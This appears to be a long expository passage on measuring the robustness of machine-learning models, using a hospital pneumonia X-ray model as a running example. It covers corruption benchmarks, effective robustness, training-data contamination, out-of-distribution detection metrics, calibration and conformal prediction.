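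The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument from the 1960s that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. A film is borderline if the model doesn't answer "pneumonia" on it but does on some similar film. Suppose a borderline film exists. By Moore-closure, "not borderline" is a trustworthy behaviour. The model fails to show this behaviour on that film, so by Countermodels there is a film t on which the model robustly fails to show it. So t and all films similar to t are borderline. The model never answers "pneumonia" on a borderline film, so it doesn't answer "pneumonia" on any film similar to t. But then t isn't borderline, a contradiction. So there are no borderline films, and the model has no boundary between "pneumonia" and everything else.

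Hornischer considers three ways to define robustness precisely. We can compare them by placing films on a line from clearly healthy to clear pneumonia and having the model answer "pneumonia" whenever a film's position x is above 0.

Uniform robustness uses the same margin everywhere. With a margin of 1, the answer is robust only when x is at least 1. If only behaviours that are robust wherever they occur count as trustworthy, all four principles hold, but the theorem then rules out every interesting behaviour. Hornischer considers this notion too strong.

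Non-uniform robustness requires only that each input have some margin, however small. An answer given for every x above 0 is then robust at each of those points, even at a millionth, where the margin is a millionth. This requirement avoids the impossibility but is too weak. An ordinary neural network is continuous, so if it answers "pneumonia" whenever its score exceeds 0.9, that answer is automatically robust in this sense, even if the network is untrained.

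Probabilistic robustness requires that the answer stay the same on most similar inputs. Suppose similar films follow a bell curve around x with a standard deviation of 1, and the answer must hold for more than 70% of them. The answer is then robust when x is above 0.52. Hornischer finds this notion the most promising of the three but leaves open whether it is satisfactory. It violates Factivity, because an answer can hold for most inputs similar to a given input without holding for that input itself, but the theorem needs only a weaker version of Factivity.

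The Countermodels principle fails in the non-uniform version and in a small example that Hornischer constructs for the probabilistic version. The principle is plausible for ordinary answers. For example, a model that recognises the digit 7 should robustly not see a 7 in a completely black image. But the proof applies the principle to "not borderline", where it requires a film surrounded entirely by borderline films. Under non-uniform robustness, the only borderline film on the line is the one at exactly 0, so no film there meets this requirement. Boundaries are thin, so there is no reason to expect such a film, and Countermodels is the premise to doubt in the general theorem.

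The simple theorem doesn't use Countermodels, so one has to reject a different assumption. The best candidate is the requirement that a trustworthy answer be robust on every film that gets it. If the patient's condition really changes from pneumonia to healthy somewhere along the chain, the model's answer should change too. The hospital wants to prevent a tiny change from turning "pneumonia" directly into "healthy", and abstention can do that. If the system refers every film between −0.5 and 0.5 to a radiologist, no step shorter than 1 leads from one diagnosis to the other.

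None of these notions guarantees that a robust answer is correct. The adult model may label a child's film healthy when the child has pneumonia, and keep that label under every small change. Whether an answer is robust also depends on which changes are considered. The letter model's answer is fragile if removing a letter counts as a small change, but may be quite stable if only changes to the lungs count.

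### A requirement that covers anomalies

The hospital can combine these ideas in a requirement for the whole system, including the radiologist who reads the referred films. It states the domain and the period, and lists groups of inputs that matter, both ordinary and anomalous. For each group g, it decides which responses are acceptable and sets a tolerable failure rate e_g. It also sets a minimum share c of ordinary films that the model must diagnose correctly by itself. The system is reliable if

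P(unacceptable response | g) ≤ e_g for every listed group g, and

P(correct diagnosis by the model | ordinary films) ≥ c

This requires good average performance within each group and, like Lohn's proposal for certifiers, limits each group's failure rate separately. It doesn't require the same answer on every similar film, so Hornischer's chain argument doesn't apply. A system that refers everything fails the second condition.

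Suppose the hospital allows unacceptable responses on up to 5% of films in each group and sets c at 80%. The adult model meets the requirement if adults are the only listed group. If the list also includes children, the model fails when it diagnoses every film. A system that uses the model for adults and sends children's films to a radiologist can pass if the radiologist misreads no more than 5% of them.

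The letter model passes on adults and on children. It fails only if someone lists films on which the letter is missing or printed at random. Leaving those films off the list would mean approving a system whose error rate could jump from 2% to 50% after a software update. The omission would do no damage if the model depended on the letter only as harmlessly as Vandenburgh's z depends on y.

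## Measuring accuracy on anomalous inputs

To check a requirement like this one, the hospital needs unusual films with known diagnoses and a rule for scoring the model's answers. If it creates the unusual films by artificially damaging ordinary ones, they may not resemble anything a real scanner produces. Several popular scoring rules can also rank a worse model above a better one.

### Where the inputs come from

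The easiest way to get damaged images is to damage ordinary ones. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the ImageNet-C benchmark by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's held-out photographs, including pixel noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. A foggy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so nobody has to label it again. Testers can largely attribute a change in the model's answer to the corruption they applied, but not entirely, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed files, so every noisy image is also slightly compressed. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports that researchers have used slightly different versions of the procedure, so two published scores may not be comparable.

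In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes in images is mostly a poor guide to robustness to natural ones. Among models trained on extra data or specifically for robustness, and after adjusting for each model's ordinary accuracy, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues had collected. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better than others for predicting robustness to natural changes.

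Testers can instead collect real data from other places or later years. *WILDS* (2020) is a set of such tests, one of which uses pictures from wildlife cameras. Ecologists train a model on pictures from some cameras and then use it on pictures from new cameras, where the lighting, camera angle, vegetation and mix of animals differ. The test is realistic, but these all change at once, so the ecologists can't tell from a drop in accuracy what to fix.

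Another approach is to keep only inputs that an existing model gets wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of downloaded, labelled photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. According to Taori and colleagues, models weaker than ResNet-50 do little better than chance on these photographs, while for stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. They also mention a language test built in this way. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Inputs chosen this way may be hard only for the models that existed at the time.

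Simulation lets testers stage events that would be too rare or dangerous to arrange in reality, and repeat them thousands of times, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator. For language models, testers paraphrase a question so that the right answer stays the same. For systems that use other software, they inject faults, for example by making a database return an error halfway through a task. Both methods give testers good control, because they know exactly what they changed. However, a paraphrase can alter the meaning without anyone noticing, and real faults often occur in combinations that testers didn't think to inject.

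### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a model by comparing its errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the share of wrong answers on corruption c at strength s, then

corruption error for c = Σₛ E(s, c) ÷ Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error averages this ratio over the 15 corruptions, and a lower score is better. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on average across the corruptions. Because the score is relative to AlexNet's errors, it doesn't show how often a model is right.

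Dividing by AlexNet's error rate stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 90% of noisy images and 55% of brightened ones. If another model then classifies one more image in every hundred correctly, its corruption error falls by 1.1 points for noise but 1.8 points for brightness.

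The 15 corruptions also count equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each by how often it occurs. A hospital has good reason to care more about motion blur than about snow. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) raises the related problem that corruptions can overlap, meaning that models that perform well on one also tend to perform well on the other. ImageNet-C includes three kinds of pixel noise, so if these overlap, the average counts largely the same ability three times.

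A model can lower its mean corruption error simply by becoming more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on undamaged photographs:

relative corruption error for c = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] ÷ Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

ResNet-50 averaged 105% on this measure. It made far fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), but damage raised its error rate slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. A flaw of the relative version is that a model that is always wrong gets a perfect score of 0, because damage cannot raise its error rate.

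Despite these faults, the mean corruption error can show which model handles damaged images better when held-out accuracy does not. DenseNet-121 misclassified 25.6% of undamaged photographs, more than ResNet-50 did, but its mean corruption error was lower, at 73.4%. Someone choosing between the two for use with a poor camera would have wrongly picked ResNet-50 if they had relied on held-out accuracy.

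### Perturbed accuracy as a share of baseline accuracy

A simpler score divides accuracy on perturbed inputs by accuracy on the original ones:

ratio = perturbed accuracy ÷ baseline accuracy

A ratio of 0.95 means that the model keeps 95% of its accuracy. The ratio is easy to understand and lets readers compare tests of different difficulty, but it can favour a weaker model.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
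|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 57% | 85% |
| Ratio | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Loss in points | 3 | 10 |
| Growth in errors | 1.08 times | 3 times |

The stronger model's accuracy on perturbed inputs is 28 percentage points higher, but the weaker model looks better on all three comparisons with the baseline. A model that guesses at random between two labels looks even better, with a ratio of 1.

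The ratio can also fall when neither accuracy has fallen. If developers raise a model's baseline accuracy from 90% to 95% and its perturbed accuracy stays at 81%, the ratio drops from 0.90 to 0.85. Perturbed accuracy is more useful for choosing a model, but the ratio helps to diagnose errors. The weaker model fails on 40% of ordinary inputs, so its developers would gain little by working on perturbations first.

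### The worst group and the worst version

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group on a list:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of accuracy in group g

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most land birds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst group, where a group is one combination of bird type and background. The network had evidently used the background as a shortcut. The researchers then trained it to minimise its error in whichever group was doing worst, with a strong penalty to keep it from fitting the training images too closely. Worst-group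 accuracy rose to 84.6%, while average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Worst-group accuracy depends on someone listing the right groups, and the same problem can recur inside a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the smallest group in Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably. Methods that do well on the original groups may therefore rely on the particular mix of examples in those groups.

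Worst-group accuracy can also be low by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% in each of 20 groups, and the hospital tests 100 films from each. There is a 73% chance that the lowest of the 20 scores is 91% or less. If one group consists of films too overexposed for anyone to read, every model will have a low worst-group accuracy, however accurate it is on the other groups. The hospital can avoid this second problem by setting a separate limit for each group, because it can then require the model to refer unreadable films.

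A related score takes the worst of several versions of each input. If K is a fixed set of changes, including no change, then

worst-version accuracy = share of inputs on which the model is right under every change in K

Taori and colleagues use a score of this kind for video, counting a clip as correct only if the model is right on every frame within ten frames of a chosen one. People can barely tell these frames apart, so an error on any of them is hard to excuse.

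Worst-version accuracy, the share of images a model gets right under every change, can be much lower than its average accuracy across the changes. Suppose a model is right on 95% of images under each of ten changes. If its errors always fall on the same images, its worst-version accuracy is also 95%. If they fall independently, it is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰), because different changes cause errors on different images. An attacker who could choose among the ten changes for each image would then succeed on about 40% of images, rather than 5%.

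Adding changes to the test can lower the score but never raise it. In the independent case, the score would be 36% with 20 changes, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set of changes. A model with a high score may still fail if an attacker uses a change outside that set.

### Effective robustness

Since models with higher held-out accuracy often do better on shifted data too, researchers who invent a training method want to know whether it has done more than raise ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, even though it has the lower accuracy on both tests. Their measure, effective robustness, is

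ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the shifted accuracy expected of ordinary models with the same acc₁. For example, the line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet predicts that a model that gets 76% on the old photographs will get about 64.2% on the new ones. If the model gets 66% on the new ones instead, its effective robustness is 1.8 points.

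In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that most of the techniques they tested gave little or no effective robustness on natural changes. Training on much larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped, but one network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness, at −0.23 points.

A method with positive effective robustness may still not be worth using. On one video test, models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50 models with this training were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without it. The training had lowered ordinary accuracy so much that the score predicted by β was very low, and the models scored above it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a method causes, and ask for both numbers to be positive. A hospital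 needs only acc₂ to decide which model will do better on the shifted films.

The expected accuracy also depends on which standard test is used. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group looked more robust when the standard test was drawn from the other group's dataset. A model does relatively badly on a standard test unlike its own training data, so β predicts too low an accuracy on the anomalous inputs, and the model's actual accuracy looks impressive by comparison.

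To fix this, they predict accuracy on the shifted data from both standard tests, fitting a plane instead of a line. They applied this method to models trained on LAION, a huge collection of images and captions from the web. The models' average effective robustness was 5.96 points using ImageNet alone and zero using both tests.

### Tests that the training data already covered

The LAION models were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. CLIP had impressed researchers because it recognised objects in sketches and paintings much better than earlier models. The quantity of data alone doesn't explain this, since *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) points out that enlarging a training set without changing its distribution leaves effective robustness the same. The web also contains many sketches and paintings,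 so CLIP's training data may have included similar images.

An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. But about 11 million other drawings, paintings and similar pictures ("renditions") remained in the data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these renditions matter to CLIP's performance. The paper distinguishes sample contamination, in which the training data contain particular test images, from domain contamination, in which they contain other images of the same style.

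They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to pick out 57 million natural images. They then trained a small CLIP model on only these images and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. They also removed natural photographs from the rendition tests and renditions from the photograph tests.

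| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Including renditions in the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions and made little difference on photographs. Most of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to unfamiliar styles therefore came from training on images in those styles. The model trained only on natural images could still recognize some renditions, and the researchers found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

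These models were small, but the relative loss stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect larger models to show a similar loss. The loss may vary with the kind of change. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) examines robustness separately for ten visual factors, such as an object's shape or pattern. CLIP models were generally more robust than other ImageNet models on six of the factors, and no single source of training data was best on all ten.

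Contamination makes it hard to judge the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on these benchmarks. They make far fewer errors than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but Shi and colleagues' correction for contamination requires full knowledge of the training data, which the developers of the strongest models keep private. A high score on sketches shows that such a model can recognise sketches, which is a good reason to use it for sorting them. But the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a kind of image that was not in its training data.

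The hospital could test a web-trained model on films taken after the model's training ended. This rules out sample contamination, but earlier films from the same type of scanner may still have been in the training data. If they were, the result can still show how well the model performs on that scanner, but it may be a poor guide to how the model would perform on a new one.

### Predicting success under other conditions

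The scores above all describe inputs that somebody has tested. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, try to predict how often a model will succeed when conditions differ from those of the test. They divide the possible situations into regions, measure the success rate in each, and weight it by how often the region will occur in use:

ML Dependability = Σ_d p(region d in use) × (success rate in region d during testing)

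The fall in accuracy during the hospital's outbreak was simple to calculate from the model's success rates on pneumonia and healthy films, without any new test.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. Three numbers describe a situation: the obstacle's speed, the time it starts moving and the distance to the goal. In 100,000 random tests, the robot succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly by not reaching the goal in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. The researchers split the range of each number into ten, which gave 1,000 regions, and predicted all three rates for four new sets of conditions. The predictions were within two percentage points of the rates measured in another 100,000 simulations for each set.

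The robot hit the obstacle only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away, and the tests spread goals evenly from 0 to 50 inches. This makes it easy to reproduce the prediction for goals between 30 and 50 inches away. That range made up 40% of the tests and included every collision, so if all goals fall within it, the collision rate should rise from 5.47% to about 13.7% (5.47 ÷ 0.4).

Separating harmful failures from harmless ones also helped the researchers find a fix. They capped the network's goal-distance input at just under 38 inches. The robot could still move past this point, but it tended to wait for the obstacle to pass. The collision rate fell to 0.007%, and the success rate rose to 95.19%.

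The method makes strong assumptions. The tester must know how often each region will occur in use and must have tested every region at least once. A few variables must also describe everything that affects the outcome, which is true of this robot but not of X-rays, where two patients of the same age on the same scanner can have very different films. The number of regions also grows quickly, from 1,000 with three variables to 10 billion with ten, if each variable has ten divisions. Even the robot's regions received only about 100 tests each. By the rule of three, a region without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3%, which would matter a great deal if the robot spent most of its time there. O'Brien and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work.

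Reweighting works when familiar situations become more or less common, but it can't estimate a model's accuracy on collapsed lungs if the hospital has never tested the model on one.

### Agreement instead of accuracy

Accuracy records only whether the top answer is right. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that using it to measure robustness lacks a theoretical justification. They propose a measure called posterior agreement, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns before and after a change. In simplified form, the agreement for one input is

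Σ_y p(y | original) × p(y | changed)

where y runs over the labels. Suppose two models both give an original film a 90% probability of pneumonia. After some noise, the first still gives 90% and the second gives 60%. If the patient has pneumonia, both are right both times, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Their agreement does, at 0.82 for the first (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.58 for the second (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The second model is closer to changing its answer, and a little more noise might be enough.

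Carvalho and colleagues tested the measure on adversarial attacks and changes of domain, and reported that it distinguished between models better than accuracy-based measures did. It needs no labels, so the hospital could compute it on every unusual film it receives without paying a radiologist to label it.

However, posterior agreement doesn't use the right answers, so it cannot show whether the model's answers are right. A model that gives every film a 99% probability of being healthy has an agreement of 0.98 under any change, even though it misses every case of pneumonia. Posterior agreement is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy on unusual films, but it could help the hospital decide which ones a radiologist should label first.

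## Measuring whether a model recognises inputs it cannot handle

A model that would misread an unusual film does little harm if the system flags the film and a radiologist reads it instead. So besides accuracy, the hospital needs to measure how well the system identifies films it should not diagnose. Researchers have studied this through three separate questions: whether the input is unusual, whether the model's stated confidence is right, and whether the model should answer.

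Whether an input is unusual, whether the model's stated confidence is accurate, and whether a radiologist should read the film are separate questions. A film of a child with a pacemaker is unusual, but it doesn't need to be referred if the model diagnoses it correctly. A faint shadow on an ordinary adult's film is not unusual, and the model's stated confidence of 60% may be exactly right. A radiologist should still read that film.

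### Scoring how unusual an input is

A detector computes a number for each input and flags the input if the number passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use the model's own output. The X-ray model first computes a score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label c) = exp(score of c) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all labels

The classifier converts its scores for each X-ray film into probabilities, so scores of 3 for "pneumonia" and 1 for "healthy" become 88% and 12%. The detector flags a film if its highest class probability is low, on the theory that strange inputs get similar scores for every class. But if a film of a collapsed lung, which fits neither class, happens to get scores of 5 and 1, the highest probability is 98% and the detector does not flag it.

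Other detectors look at the network's features, the list of numbers z that it computes for each film just before the label scores. They find the average features μ_c of each class in the training data and measure how far the new film is from the nearest average. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each feature normally varies:

distance² = smallest over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

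Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a film that is 10 away from the average on the first has a squared distance of 1. A film that is 4 away from the average on the second has a squared distance of 16, so it counts as more unusual.

A third kind of detector fits a density model to the training inputs and flags inputs with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how badly this can fail. They report density in bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density. Their model of the CIFAR-10 photographs gave new photographs from the same collection an average of 3.46 bits per dimension and images of house numbers 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits, and a typical house-number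 image had about 2^3300 times the density of a typical photograph.

Averaging five models did not help. The cause seems to be the same as in the example of the two bell curves, since the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less. Making any image greyer raised the density the model assigned to it, and images of a single colour received the highest density. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the photographs than to the house numbers.

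### AUROC and the false-positive rate

The most common measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input. If u is the detector's score, then

AUROC = P(u(anomaly) > u(normal)) + ½ P(u(anomaly) = u(normal))

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Li and colleagues use a small example to show that a better density model can be a worse detector. Normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model of the normal values flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model that places the normal values far to the left flags only large values and has an AUROC of 0.921. It does better only because the foreign values lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC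 would be 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but the hospital has to pick one. A second measure is the share of normal inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalies. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) calls this "FPR at 95%". Li and colleagues use the same name for the share of anomalies that the detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. The two can differ a lot for the same detector, so readers have to check which one a paper reports.

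Henriksson and colleagues tested three older detectors on four networks trained on CIFAR-10. When the anomalies were other everyday photographs, AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89, but to catch 95% of the anomalies, the detectors had to flag 46% to 72% of normal images. Results also depended heavily on the network. On images of pure random noise, one detector had an AUROC of 0.998 with one network and 0.055 with another, so with the second network it nearly always ranked noise as more normal than real photographs.

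### When one film in a thousand is an anomaly

Suppose the hospital receives 100,000 films, including 100 anomalies, and has a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags only 5% of normal films. It raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, or about 53 false alarms for each anomaly it catches. In general, if π is the share of anomalies, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

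P(anomaly | alarm) = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

which here is 1.9%. By the standards of most benchmarks this is an excellent detector. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. In a test with as many anomalies as normal films, 95% of its alarms would be correct. To get down to one false alarm per anomaly caught, it could wrongly flag only about one normal film in 1,050.

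The detector may still be worth using. A radiologist who reads the 5,090 flagged films will find 95 of the 100 anomalies without looking at the other 94,910. Without the detector, the hospital would miss all 100. The detector therefore prevents 95 misses but adds 4,995 false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing an anomaly is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is plausibly that much worse when a false alarm takes a radiologist a minute, but much less plausibly when every alarm makes a car brake hard.

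The best threshold therefore depends on how common anomalies are, which can change. Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, proposed monitoring batches of inputs for such changes. They built streams of 4,000 images in which 1% of the first half belonged to classes absent from training, and between 2% and 25% of the second half. Methods that compared the distribution of scores in each batch with the usual one detected the change much better than tracking the average highest class probability did. The hospital could similarly count its alarms. In a batch of 1,000 films it would normally expect about 51, give or take 7, but 140 if a faulty scanner raised the share of anomalies to 10%. The count would not reveal a single anomalous film, such as that of a child with a pacemaker.

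These calculations assume that the hospital knows its detection rate. It can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary films, but according to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), there is no reasonable way to quantify the detection rate for unknown inputs in absolute terms, because nobody has a representative sample of them. Simple checks of known conditions are easier to quantify. If half of a driving model's out-of-scope cases come from cars outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those, it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. The hospital could do the same calculation for a check on the patient's age.

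### Atypical features and foreign origins

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier cannot establish whether an input came from a different distribution from the training data. A classifier learns features that separate its own labels, so these detectors can measure only whether those features are atypical or whether the predicted label is uncertain. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

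A model's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is anomalous. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a model can be unsure which label applies even though the photograph is in-distribution. Detectors based on uncertainty separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Models also often labelled foreign images confidently. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, detectors that used the model's outputs let through more than 60% of foreign images on average when set to accept 95% of normal ones. If one input in 1,000 were anomalous, such a detector would raise at least 125 false alarms for each anomaly it caught.

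The obvious remedies helped only in places:

- Choosing the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but this required knowing the foreign images in advance, and the best features for one set of foreign images made detection worse on others.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to its examples. A model of keyboards and porcupines that had seen cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" could place bottles and cans there, but not hamsters and mice.
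- Training a model to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection of most new classes, but cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered images that it should still have recognised.

Training on much more varied data improves detection, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the network learns features beyond those its labels require. But the problem remained even with features from a very large network trained on web-scale data. A linear classifier using those features, trained on labelled examples of both normal and foreign images, scored below 0.95 AUROC on a hard test.

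A detector that does not flag ordinary-looking films from another hospital fails by Li and colleagues' standard but still serves the hospital well, so this part of the objection matters less to the hospital than it seems to. The more serious part is that the features may omit what distinguishes a collapsed lung from a healthy one, in which case no rule for combining them will help.

### A trained class among the anomalies

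A faulty benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on a collection of scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Memos were the supposedly out-of-distribution class, but they were also in the training data and the data used to fit the detector. The detector rightly treated them as familiar, and the test counted this as failure. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

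When there is such a leak, a classifier that has labelled examples separates the leaked class almost perfectly, while detectors without labels do badly. A test for this pattern found 18 of 20 leaks that Balachandran created on purpose and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard benchmark pairs, which Balachandran attributes to the similarity of the two image collections. The leak is an easy mistake to make, but it does not discredit the standard benchmarks.

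The corrected results give Li and colleagues some support. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier trained with labelled examples of the anomalies reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those examples matched it. The features often contained the information needed to detect the anomalies, but a detector fitted only to normal data had no basis for selecting it.

### What normal data alone can teach

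Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. They call detection learnable over a set of pairs of normal and foreign distributions if there is one algorithm whose expected error, for every pair in the set, approaches that of the best available detector as the training data grow. If the set contains all pairs, detection is not learnable, because the two distributions may overlap. Suppose 1% of normal films are slightly blurred. Whether to flag blurred films then depends on how common blur is among the anomalies, which cannot be learned from normal films, however many there are.

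Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can be unlearnable even when foreign and normal inputs do not overlap. Foreign inputs may still lie arbitrarily close to normal ones, and infinitely many boundaries then fit any finite set of examples. Detection becomes learnable if every foreign input is more than a known distance τ from every normal one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and it wrongly flags fewer normal ones as examples accumulate. If the normal inputs also fit inside a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

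These positive results are the best theoretical argument for detectors. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images whose classes and style clearly differ from the training images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data often have such clear differences. But the differences have to exist in whatever space the detector measures. Dogs and cats look different to people, but they overlapped almost entirely in the features of the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

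### Whether the stated confidence is right

A detector's score only has to put inputs in the right order. A stated confidence of 90% can be checked more strictly, because nine in ten of the films that receive it should have the right diagnosis. A model is calibrated if this holds at every level of confidence. To measure calibration, testers usually sort films into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

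ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

If a model averages 99% confidence and 98% accuracy on 8,000 films, and 80% confidence and 70% accuracy on the other 2,000, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.028.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is not useful. If it gives every film a confidence of 97.2% and is right on 97.2% of them, its ECE is zero, but its confidence does not help the hospital choose which films to refer. Another model might give 99% on nine films in ten and 81% on the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. Its accuracy is also 97.2% and its ECE is also zero. The Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)² with an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, distinguishes the two models. It is 0.0272 for the first and 0.0243 for the second, and lower is better.

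A model that is calibrated on last year's films may not stay calibrated when the data change. Suppose a model is calibrated when 10% of films show pneumonia, and it gives one film a 50% probability of pneumonia. The odds before looking at the film were 1 to 9, so the evidence in the film must have multiplied them by 9. In an outbreak where 40% of films show pneumonia, the starting odds are 2 to 3, and multiplying by 9 gives 6 to 1, or 86%. The model still returns 50%. The hospital can correct this if it knows the new share of pneumonia, but most shifts are harder to describe. If a film shows a collapsed lung and the model has no label for that, every label it can give is wrong, so any confidence above zero is too high.

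Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) knew of no earlier rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift, so in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* they built one that measured both accuracy and calibration. The two retinal models in D'Amour and colleagues' study show why such a test is needed, because their calibration differed markedly only on images from the new camera.

### Conformal prediction

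Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of labels that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, say 95%. It works with any model:

1. The hospital takes 999 labelled films that it did not use in training and computes 1 − p(right label) for each.
2. It sorts these numbers and notes the 950th smallest, q.
3. For a new film, it returns every label whose value of 1 − p is at most q.

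If the new film comes from the same distribution, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the first 950. When the set contains both labels, the system can refer the film to a radiologist.

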